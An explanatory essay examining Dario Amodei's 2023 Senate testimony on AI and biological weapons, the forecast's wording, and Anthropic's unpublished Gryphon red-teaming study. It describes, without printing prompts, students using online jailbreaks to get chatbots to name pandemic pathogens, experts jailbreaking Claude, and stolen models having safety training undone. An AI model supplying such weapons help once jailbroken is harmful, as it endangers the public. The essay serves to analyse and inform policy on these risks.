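# Dario Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony on AI and biological weapons

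## The hearing and its setting

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period is almost over, and people still disagree about whether he was right. One reason is that Anthropic has not published the study he relied on. Another is that he predicted what AI systems would be able to help a malicious person do, which neither the absence of an attack nor a model's high scores on biology exams would settle. Researchers were still trying to measure how much AI helps in 2026, in papers such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

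### The hearing

Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which had eleven members. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). The hearing ran from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building, according to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

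Five senators attended: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn and Jon Ossoff. Ossoff asked no questions. Many senators were flying back to Washington that day, and Blumenthal, who had landed less than an hour before, apologised for being a little late.

Three witnesses testified under oath. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of the research institute Mila, did some of the neural network research that modern AI builds on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Amodei was the only witness who ran a company selling AI.

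Blumenthal wanted to move from general principles to enforceable laws. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that Section 230 gives social media companies. Besides biology, the senators asked that afternoon about fake election material, voice-cloning scams, musicians' livelihoods, the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan, and the pay of contractors in Kenya who had screened violent text for ChatGPT.

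### Anthropic and Claude 2

Amodei had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By July 2023 it had raised $1.5 billion in venture funding, according to Fast Company Middle East, and Quartz put its valuation at $4 billion. Google was an investor. Amodei told Hawley that he didn't remember exactly how large Google's stake was, but agreed that press reports of $300 million for at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct. He also said that Google controlled no board seats.

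Anthropic had released its newest product, Claude 2, two weeks before the hearing. Anyone in the United States or Britain could talk to it through a public website, and businesses could build it into their own software. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) reports that the model scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, up from 73.0% for the previous version, and 71.2% on a Python coding test, up from 56.0%. Users could give it hundreds of pages to read at once. It was a weak system by later standards, but Amodei's warning concerned its successors more than Claude 2 itself.

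Anthropic also reported that Claude 2 was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts. The company acknowledged that no model was immune from "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. Daniela Amodei told Fast Company Middle East, "if you attack it all day, you can probably jailbreak it." Anthropic did not mention biology in the announcement, although by Dario Amodei's account it had been studying the subject for months.

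### LLMs, red teaming and uplift

Claude 2 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared such models in written testimony to a phone's auto-complete on a far larger and more complex scale. beSpacific's *Oversight of A.I.* reproduces that testimony.

Two other terms, "red teaming" and "safeguards", come up throughout the debate about AI and biology, and people often confuse them. Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans that guard against misuse. Suppose a bakery puts an LLM on its website and instructs it to keep the house sourdough recipe secret. An employee who then spends a day trying to trick it into giving the recipe away is red teaming. If the employee succeeds, the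 bakery knows its safeguards have a weakness.

In the debate about AI and weapons, uplift means how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available resources, such as internet search. A model that reveals dangerous information may provide little uplift, because much the same information may already be in books. Measuring uplift requires giving one group books and a search engine, giving a second group the model as well, and comparing their results. A red team can get alarming transcripts from a model that provides almost no uplift, and it can also miss uplift that would show up only when people tried to use what the model had told them.

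In the summer of 2023, no one knew how much uplift AI provided in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper from that June, left open whether the LLMs of the day were any better than search engines at teaching "dual-use" topics, which are useful for legitimate research but can also be used to cause harm. It gave reasons to expect that LLMs could become better. An LLM can combine knowledge from many sources and explain it at a beginner's level. It can also point out a factor that the user didn't know to ask about, which a search engine rarely does.

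### Warnings before July 2023

Jason Matheny had raised AI and biological weapons in the Senate before Amodei did, in testimony to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 March 2023. Matheny was the president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and had previously directed the US intelligence community's advanced research agency and served on the National Security Council staff. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the grave security challenges for which the country was unprepared, along with new cyber weapons and large-scale disinformation. The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefence, because AI might help someone design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

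Matheny was worried about worse weapons, whereas Amodei was worried that more people would be able to make them. Matheny gave no date and cited no study on the biological point, which took up a few lines of a three-page statement. He returned to the subject on 19 April before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where he said that the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which there were no reliable defences kept him up at night.

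Blumenthal's subcommittee held its first hearing on the matter on 16 May. Attendance was much better, with nine of its members and four other senators present. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that Blumenthal opened with a recording in what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. The witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's methods.

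Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI over rules for the technology itself, and Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine models before their wide release. When Ossoff pressed Altman to say which capabilities should trigger a licence, Altman first offered to send a considered answer later. Then, "in the spirit of just opining", he named two: the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to "help create novel biological agents". The head of Anthropic's main rival had therefore proposed a legal threshold based on biological capability before Amodei testified, though he did not suggest that any model was near it.

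In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people without scientific training had one hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four students and instructors took part, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences sat out. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and several other chatbots.

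By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and offered general guidance on obtaining them. They refused only occasionally. Two groups got around the refusals with jailbreaks they found online, and the third encountered no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They called for outside experts to evaluate new models before release, for developers to remove a small set of hazardous papers from training data, and for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen every order.

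The exercise can't support so strong a conclusion, for reasons stated openly in the paper's methods section, which describes it as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", with no detailed records and no repetition beyond the use of three groups. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they knew better than most people what to ask. No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise was red teaming by amateurs and could not measure uplift. It also could not show whether a novice would have made progress with the advice, because nobody tried any laboratory work.

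Soice and colleagues also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to the scarcity of public information about which pathogens could cause one, rather than to limits in the models. That explanation may be right, but an hour of conversation with chatbots did not test it.

On 18 July, a week before the Senate hearing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark addressed the United Nations Security Council. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), António Guterres called the meeting the Council's first debate on AI. Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, spoke mostly about the power of private companies and the lack of agreed ways to test their systems. He mentioned biology in one sentence, as an example of misuse, saying that a system that helps people understand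 the science of biology may also be one that people can use to construct biological weapons.

Clark gave no date and mentioned no study, although Anthropic's was well advanced by then. *Artificial Intelligence*, the United Nations' official summary of the meeting, replaced his hedged "may also be" with "can also be".

### The White House commitments

Three days after Clark's speech, on 21 July, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which PBS listed as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. In the first, the companies agreed to red-team their models both internally and with outside experts before major public releases, and to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system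 could "lower barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. Amodei raised the same concern about access when he testified four days later.

The commitments had large gaps. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. Anthropic therefore had not promised the White House any biological testing of the product it was selling, though it said it was doing some. The commitments also set no standard for the tests and specified no result that would require a company to withhold a model.

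The companies promised to publicly report their safety evaluations for new models within scope, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but only as far as they could do so responsibly. The exception is sensible because a full account of what a model can contribute to a weapon might itself help an attacker. It also means a company can announce a worrying result without letting outsiders check it.

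The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Blumenthal wanted that to happen soon. Opening the hearing the following Tuesday, he praised the President for acting but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He said a number of them, on the most serious issues, promised only to give the problem attention.

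## What Amodei said, in writing and aloud

Amodei agreed with Blumenthal that companies' own efforts would not be enough. He made his case to the subcommittee in six written pages, available to senators before the hearing, and in a much shorter opening statement. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) includes a condition on his forecast that he left out when he spoke. He restated the forecast several times under questioning, in slightly different words each time, so what he predicted depends on the version.

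### Three classes of risk

In his written testimony, Amodei sorted AI risks by when they would arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias, factual errors, propaganda and threats to privacy and copyright, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be so much better at science and engineering that people could use them to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks concerned highly autonomous systems that people might fail to control. He wrote that, at the extreme, such a system could threaten humanity as a whole. He acknowledged that some concerns, such as the effect on jobs, didn't fit neatly into one category.

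Amodei wanted the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, which he said in his opening statement presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress was already considering proposals to deal with them. He thought the long-term risks were "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, so he suggested using more imminent dangers as practice.

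Amodei also wrote that because AI was improving so fast, Congress should try to set policy for the technology of two to three years later, which might be radically different from what existed in 2023.

Amodei listed biology, cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology as areas of medium-term danger. Biology was the one Anthropic had studied, and he wrote only that the company suspected similar misuse might be possible in the others.

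Amodei also asked why anyone should build the technology if its risks are so severe. He answered that the benefits would be profound if people could manage the risks, and that adversaries would take over AI if the United States gave it up. He added that the best defences against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to give warning.

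### The steps of the argument

Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require a high level of expertise and knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". In his opening statement, he added that the need for expertise in these missing steps was one of the things protecting people from attacks.

About a week later, he described the missing steps a little differently in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said the information was "scattered across a bunch of textbooks, or they're not in any textbook". Some of it was tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain through laboratory work and find hard to put into words. His example was knowing what to change next time based on how a procedure failed.

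The difference affects how plausible the forecast is. If the facts are scattered across textbooks, a large language model trained on those textbooks might well be able to assemble them. It is less obvious how a model would acquire know-how that nobody has written down, or how well it could teach it to a beginner through text.

Amodei then said that Anthropic, after six months of work with biosecurity experts, had found that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He told Patel that the models mostly couldn't do the key missing steps yet, and that even when they could, they sometimes made things up. He presented this as an early warning and did not suggest that Claude 2 was already dangerous.

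Amodei based his forecast on what he called a "straightforward" extrapolation from that finding. He tied the extrapolation to the growth of computing power and improvements in algorithms. He saw a "substantial risk" that the systems of two to three years later would be able to fill in all the missing steps. Because the forecast covered all the steps, a model that supplied most of the missing knowledge but got one essential step wrong would not fulfil it.

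Finally, he argued that this would widen the set of people capable of an attack. That doesn't necessarily follow, because someone with complete and correct instructions would still need materials, equipment and enough skill to follow them. Amodei himself described expertise as *one* of the things keeping people safe, which implies that there are others. So he could have been right about what models would know but wrong about how many more people that knowledge would enable to carry out an attack.

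### Two wordings of the forecast

In his written testimony, Amodei limited the forecast to a case in which "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He wrote in a separate sentence that what he forecast "could greatly widen" the set of people with the "technical capability" for a large-scale biological attack.

In his spoken testimony, Amodei combined the two sentences and left out the condition. He said AI systems might fill in all the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large ...". He kept the period of two to three years and the words "substantial risk".

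Leaving out the condition changes what would count as a mistake. If companies built good safeguards and no one got dangerous help from AI, that outcome would be consistent with Amodei's written prediction but would make the spoken version, taken alone, look wrong.

The change from having the "technical capability" to being enabled to "carry out" attacks is subtler. Enabling people to do something doesn't mean that they do it, but a listener who hears "carry out" is likely to picture attacks rather than the ability to make them. Amodei also dropped the "could" that had separated two steps in writing, models becoming better informed and more people becoming able to attack. Aloud, he treated both steps as one event and described the "substantial risk" of it happening.

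Amodei was probably shortening his text rather than making a bolder claim. He introduced the statement as "short remarks" and then immediately said that Anthropic had put mitigations into its own models. Later that afternoon he restated the condition in different words, and Anthropic's account of the research, published the next day, also included it. But people who watched only the opening statement heard an unconditional warning from the head of an AI company.

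Amodei did not specify in the written condition who would have to put the guardrails in place. Safeguards on Claude alone would not be enough. He wrote that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers succeeded, bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model from a company's servers, or adapt a powerful enough open-source model if one became available.

He said more about this last possibility near the end of the hearing. He told the subcommittee that a developer that controls a model can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off a user's access, but can do none of this after releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. He thought that the open models released so far posed relatively limited risks, but that future ones were on "a very dangerous path". So the condition is met only if safeguards cover every sufficiently capable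 model that an attacker could get. That is much harder than the written testimony suggests, and it means that the quality of Anthropic's safeguards alone can't excuse a failed forecast.

### Dates and odds

When Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures against dangerous AI were within human reach, Amodei returned to the forecast and described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". He said the risks from truly autonomous models were further away, though perhaps not by much. "Likely" is stronger than "substantial risk", since a risk can be substantial with a probability well below 50%. But he used the word in passing, in an answer mostly about the need to measure risks, and he probably did not mean to revise his estimate.

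Amodei gave dates later, when Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Amodei asked for testing and said there wasn't much time. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that "to focus people's minds on the biorisks", he "would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He added that "we're going to have a really bad time" if nothing was in place by then to restrain what people could do with AI systems.

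Two to three years from the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026. The dates he gave Hawley cover a wider period, because they allow some chance of trouble as early as 2024 and "2026" could run to December. The word "target" is also ambiguous. Amodei was answering a question about what Congress should do, so he may have meant the years by which controls had to be ready as much as the years in which the danger would appear. The difference matters little in practice, because he wanted the controls in place before the danger appeared.

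The next day Anthropic published a blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), with another version of the forecast. "If unmitigated", it wrote, the risks might materialise "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more". The period and the condition match the written testimony, but the threshold is lower. Anthropic described two effects that it thought were already present, though probably small. AI could speed up a bad actor who otherwise had only the internet, and it could let that person do things that would have been impossible without it. A model could have both effects to a serious degree and still be unable to supply every missing step, so the blog post's forecast is easier to call correct than the testimony's.

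Amodei gave odds only once, in the interview with Patel, published on 8 August, two weeks after the hearing. Patel reminded him that OpenAI had once held back an early language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse, and that the worry looked laughable in hindsight. Amodei, who had worked on that announcement, replied that OpenAI hadn't known whether the caution was necessary and had wanted to establish a habit of care. He said he now had far more evidence but was still uncertain. He thought there was a substantial risk of being "there" in two or three years, but added, "I wouldn't say it's 100%. It could be 50-50."

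This was an offhand remark and shouldn't be given too much weight. "Could be" makes it vaguer, and he didn't say whether the figure allowed for the chance that companies or governments would act in time. But it is the only number he offered, and it fits "substantial risk" better than "likely". A forecaster who gives even odds expects the event to happen only half the time, so the outcome alone would not show whether Amodei's judgement was good or bad. It is more informative to ask how close the models came, and whether they were improving for the reasons he gave.

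### A fair reading

The written testimony is the best guide to what Amodei meant, because he had time to choose his words and because he and Anthropic later repeated its condition about safeguards. Combined with the dates and the odds, it means he saw perhaps an even chance that by about the middle of 2026, and at the latest by the end of that year, the best AI models would be able to supply all the knowledge whose absence had kept most people from mounting a large-scale biological attack, if the models lacked effective safeguards. Many more people could then have the technical capability to mount one.

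That forecast is about capability, so it should be tested by what a model can help someone do when its safeguards are absent or defeated. A refusal from the public version of Claude or ChatGPT shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but it reveals little about how much the model could have helped without the safeguard.

Amodei later distinguished the ability to attack from the decision to do so. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that he did not expect biological attacks as soon as they became widely possible, and "in fact, I would bet against that". One of his reasons was that most disturbed people may lack the patience for a process lasting months. He still thought the risk of a major attack was serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. He wrote this two and a half years after the hearing, so it can't prove what he had in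 mind in 2023, but it is consistent with the phrase "technical capability".

Some of the vagueness can't be removed, because Amodei never defined "large-scale" or said how many people "many more" would be. He also didn't say whether he was worried about laboratory scientists from a neighbouring field or people with no training at all, which makes a great difference. In the 2026 essay he is more specific, and worries about someone with a degree in science or engineering but not in biology. It would be unfair to hold him to that description when judging the 2023 forecast, or to let him adopt it now if it suits the evidence.

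Anthropic's later summary of its warning was looser than the original. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had warned about a year earlier that frontier models, the most capable of their time, "might pose real risks" within two to three years. The risks now included cyberattacks and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biology. It is hard to imagine what could have proved that statement wrong. The original claim about filling in all the missing steps is more useful to check because it could more easily be proved wrong.

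### What he asked Congress to do

Amodei recommended that the United States secure its AI supply chain, meaning the machines that make advanced chips, the chips themselves, and the finished AI models on companies' servers. He wanted to preserve the American lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He also wanted strict cybersecurity standards to be mandatory for frontier developers, including Anthropic.

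Anthropic published its own proposals in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) on the day of the hearing. The main proposal was "two-party control", under which no employee has standing access to critical systems and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague to grant it for a limited time. Anthropic suggested that the government first demand such practices from the AI and cloud companies it buys from, and perhaps make them compulsory later.

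When Patel asked about the security of Claude 2, Amodei said that a state that made stealing the model its top priority would succeed. A thief would get the model without the monitoring and account bans that apply to the public version, so this recommendation bears directly on the condition in his forecast.

He also asked for mandatory testing and auditing. He argued that the AI models of the near future, like cars and airplanes, would be very useful but could kill people if designed badly or misused. He said new models should have to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. Tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse should come first, and others could cover bias, privacy, child safety and a system's ability to escape human control. The companies that had just made promises to the White House had already agreed to some of this testing. Amodei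 wanted a law that would extend it to all models and block the release of any that failed.

Under questioning, he conceded that the tests would sometimes be wrong. Developers would probably declare a model safe at least once and then discover that it wasn't, so the government would also need a way to recall models or have them modified. He supported a duty to report dangerous incidents. When Blumenthal asked whether the law should require testers to have particular qualifications, he agreed that they needed extensive expertise, but thought it might matter more that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked.

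Finally, he asked for money to develop the tests. He wrote that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that it was hard to discover everything a model could do without first releasing it widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for measurement standards, oversee the process. He also backed the proposed National AI Research Resource, which could fund research on testing in the public interest. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, regulation would "all be a rubber stamp". But at the end of the hearing, he told Hawley that he didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the job, as long as it happened fast.

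Amodei meant the recommendations to support one another. Controlling the supply chain would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict rules on its own companies without falling behind, and better measurement would make those rules worthwhile.

Amodei wrote in his proposals that because AI systems were so hard to control, there was "a real possibility" that strict standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped instead that companies would race to be the first to meet the standards. He did not mention the slowdown in his opening statement, where he said only that balancing risks and benefits would be difficult, and no senator asked him about it.

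Amodei has since given a different account of what Anthropic wanted in that period. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the form of the risks had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed legislation, and that the company had concluded that the right approach at the time was to require developers to disclose their safety practices and test results. He then called for binding tests, again comparing AI models to cars and airplanes. But he had already asked the Senate for binding tests in July 2023, when he told Hawley that "whatever we do, it has to happen fast".

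## The unpublished red-teaming study

Amodei based his forecast on a finding about the AI models of 2023, and most of what the public knows about that finding comes from two short documents. Anthropic published the first, a blog post that named no outside partner, the day after the hearing. Rocco Casagrande, the executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, wrote the second for a forum on AI risk convened by Senator Chuck Schumer. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023) said that Anthropic had approached his firm to red-team its models, and it described the testing in more detail than Anthropic had. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) had linked the two companies three weeks earlier.

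Casagrande's team also worked for other developers, and he often wrote about "frontier LLMs" without naming their developers. Some of his results may therefore concern models other than Claude.

### How the experts tested the model

Anthropic treated biology as a test project to measure a baseline of risk and develop a method it could repeat in other fields. Gryphon began working with AI developers in February 2023, and in late July Anthropic reported six months of research, including more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, or about four weeks' work for one person. Anthropic did not say how many experts shared the hours, but Casagrande wrote that his firm used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. When Blumenthal asked about testers' qualifications, Amodei said the key in biology had been "to have world experts and to zero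 in on a few things", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

The experts began by defining threat models, or accounts of how someone might cause harm. They considered which information would be dangerous, how a person might combine it, and how accurate a model would have to be, and how often, to be dangerous. Anthropic explained that causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information, so one harmful-sounding answer is little evidence of danger. Amodei made the same point to Patel, complaining that people had misunderstood the study. He said anyone could get a model to say "all kinds of scary things" about biology, but often they could have found the same things on Google. He thought such demonstrations made it harder to see the real danger.

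Gryphon then wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge, covering every stage of a weapons effort. The team asked each question at least ten times because an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

The experts worked through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic used on its public product. These conditions roughly matched Amodei's forecast, which concerned models without effective safeguards. But Anthropic also wrote that the experts had learned to jailbreak the model. That suggests the model still had some of its training to refuse harmful requests, in which case the results might understate what it could have done without restrictions.

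### Ten thousand attempts

Anthropic's post did not describe the most informative part of the research, a comparison with earlier models. With the developers' help, Gryphon tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. Casagrande wrote that this test "involved more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times", and that the earlier versions were significantly less able to answer them.

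Ordinary red teaming could show only what information the 2023 models could provide. Putting the same questions to weaker versions also let the team see whether the models were improving, and Amodei needed evidence of improvement to justify a forecast. He told Patel that comparing the newest models with previous ones revealed a worrying trend.

Casagrande did not explain why the test needed so many attempts, but repeated attempts can reveal correct answers that are too rare to show up in a few tries. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in every thousand attempts. Testers who ask ten times have about a 1% chance of seeing a correct answer, while testers who ask 10,000 times should see about ten. With that many attempts, they can detect a rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, even though a person who asked once would almost certainly get a wrong answer both before and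 after the rise. Amodei described this pattern in arithmetic, where a model's probability of giving the right answer can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model seems able to add.

It is unclear whether the team asked each question 10,000 times or made 10,000 attempts in total. Either way, software probably did much of the marking. Experts would have needed 167 hours to mark 10,000 answers at a minute each, about as much expert time as Anthropic reported for the whole project, and Anthropic wrote that building automated tests from expert knowledge was an important objective. If software did mark the answers, the result depends partly on how well it could recognise a correct one, which neither Anthropic nor Casagrande discussed.

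They also did not say how they simulated the earlier versions or how much worse those versions were. "Significantly" could mean a large difference or just one unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 attempts at a question, even a rise from 50% to 52% correct would pass the usual statistical test. The word probably meant more than that here, because Casagrande thought the difference would have changed his conclusion. If his team had done the study a year earlier, he wrote, it would probably have judged the risk low because the models did not understand scientific concepts. If it had waited a year, models "that could truly aid misuse might already be available".

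### The findings

Anthropic reported in its summary that frontier models could sometimes produce accurate, useful and detailed expert-level knowledge. They did so infrequently in most of the areas studied but frequently in others. Anthropic also saw signs that larger models were more capable, and it expected that access to tools might make models better still.

Anthropic concluded from this that the help LLMs without safeguards could give a bad actor was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

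Casagrande sounded more alarmed. He wrote that the models could provide useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage of the pathway, and that their ability had left him "surprised and dismayed". They could help experienced scientists with subjects outside their training, and people with less training to plan and to solve laboratory problems. A member of his team who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a dangerous virus found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with the virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

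The models' inconsistent accuracy helps reconcile the two accounts. According to Casagrande, the models often made mistakes or fabricated answers. They answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, but were nearly always accurate on only some of the critical ones.

If a task depends on ten separate pieces of information, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will get all ten right about 35% of the time. If it gets each one right only half the time, that falls to about 0.1%. This is a simplification, because a model's errors are not independent and people can ask again or check answers elsewhere. But asking again helps much less if the person can't tell which answer is correct, and a novice often couldn't, unlike Gryphon's experts. Amodei told Patel that the models' tendency to make things up was "the thing that's keeping us safe".

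The report about troubleshooting matters most for the dispute over tacit knowledge, because Amodei's example of a missing step was diagnosing a failed procedure, and a trained virologist said a model could already do some of that. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, was sceptical. She told Semafor that each stage of such work requires different, highly trained people, and that AI could not replicate the hands-on wisdom they gain in a laboratory.

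Both of them could be right, because a model may be good at suggesting why an experiment failed and still be unable to give someone the skill to do it properly. Measuring how much the advice helped would have required watching people try to use it.

### The safeguards that followed

Anthropic said the research had also helped it find ways to reduce the danger. Amodei told the senators that the company had used "constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, to make its models less likely to answer potentially harmful questions about biology. It had also built systems to identify and stop users who broke its rules.

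Anthropic added in its post that the training changes helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. The company also used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to filter what passed between the model and its users. These filters made it harder to obtain the series of expert-level answers that a bad actor would need. Anthropic had put both measures into its public model by the time it published the post.

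Anthropic said that the training changes "meaningfully reduce" harmful outputs but gave no figures, so a reader can't tell whether a determined user would have needed twice as many attempts to get past them or a thousand times as many. Anthropic also didn't say how often the new measures blocked legitimate questions from biologists.

Amodei told Patel that, with the methods then available, this kind of training only teaches a model not to reveal its underlying knowledge and abilities, which "don't disappear". Someone who stole the model could therefore try to undo the training.

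Gryphon later did a second project for Anthropic about which kinds of misuse the company should train its models to refuse. It held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who discussed dangerous scenarios and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. Casagrande was concerned that developers might focus so much on weapons that they overlooked other kinds of biological harm. This work could guide the design of safeguards, but it relied on expert opinion and did not measure uplift.

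### What Anthropic kept private

Amodei told the senators that he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". Anthropic and Casagrande left out most of what an outside scientist would need to check them:

- the questions, the model's answers, and the threat models that determined which answers counted as dangerous
- the scores, including how often the models were wrong and on which kinds of question
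- the rules for marking an answer, and whether different experts would have given it the same mark
- the number of experts, and which versions of Claude they tested
- the size of the difference between the newer and the earlier versions
- any evidence that the missing steps really were missing from Google and textbooks.

The last omission concerns an assumption in Amodei's argument that some important knowledge is very hard to find without a specialist. The assumption is plausible, and people with decades of experience in biosecurity may be good judges of it, but someone could have tested it by asking capable people to look for the information.

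Amodei wrote that Anthropic had briefed US government officials and people at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting", and he offered a private briefing to any interested senator. Anthropic was also briefing other AI companies and trying out a "responsible disclosure process", through which companies could tell each other about risks and remedies. At the hearing, Amodei said this process was meant more to alert other companies than to inform the public. Casagrande also briefed White House officials, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

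The officials' reaction is weak evidence that the findings were right. Amodei didn't name the officials in his testimony or say whether they had examined the data or only listened to a presentation. They could have found a presentation disquieting without checking it for mistakes.

Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive", and there is a good case for withholding some of them. The rubric would show an attacker which gaps in knowledge experts consider critical. Scores for each question would show where a model's advice was reliable, and a record of the jailbreaks might help people defeat the safeguards on public models.

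The case for withholding the rest is much weaker. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of experts, the overall proportion of correct answers, or the average improvement from one version to the next. More than four months after Anthropic's post, Casagrande disclosed the number of repetitions and that there had been a comparison with earlier versions. Anthropic could presumably have disclosed that much in July, when senators were deciding how seriously to take its chief executive's warning.

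### The missing comparison

Even full publication would have left the main question open, because the study was not designed to measure uplift. It had no comparison group using only a search engine. The testers were experts, whereas Amodei was worried about people who lacked expertise. The experts judged the model's written answers, and no one tried to carry out the steps.

Casagrande wrote that the red teaming alone "does not determine if that knowledge is enabling by itself" and could not establish that an LLM was a better source than a search engine or even a library. He called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison "a major shortcoming of our work so far". The only comparison he could offer was a small experiment by RAND and Gryphon, whose results he described as preliminary.

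Anthropic also acknowledged the gap, though less directly. Under the heading of future research, it wrote that a "very important experiment" would be to measure how much LLMs speed up progress towards harm compared with, for example, a search engine. Yet earlier in the same post it had said that LLMs could accelerate a bad actor "relative to solely having internet access". It rightly introduced that claim with "we think", since it had not yet tested it.

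Gryphon could have run part of the missing experiment fairly cheaply, because it already had a rubric and people who could mark the answers, and this part required no laboratory work. It could have asked biologists, or people without scientific training, to answer the same questions using only the internet and a library, with the same time limit as a group using the model. The comparison would have shown whether the model supplied knowledge that people could not easily get elsewhere, but not whether they could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

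Expert red teaming can still help rule out danger. If specialists spend months trying to get a piece of knowledge from a model and never succeed, a novice probably won't either. If they do succeed, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have relied on knowing what to ask and which answers to ignore. The specialists in the 2023 study did succeed, which gave Anthropic good reason to add safeguards and pay for better experiments, but much less reason to be confident about how many more people could carry out an attack.

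### The public criticism

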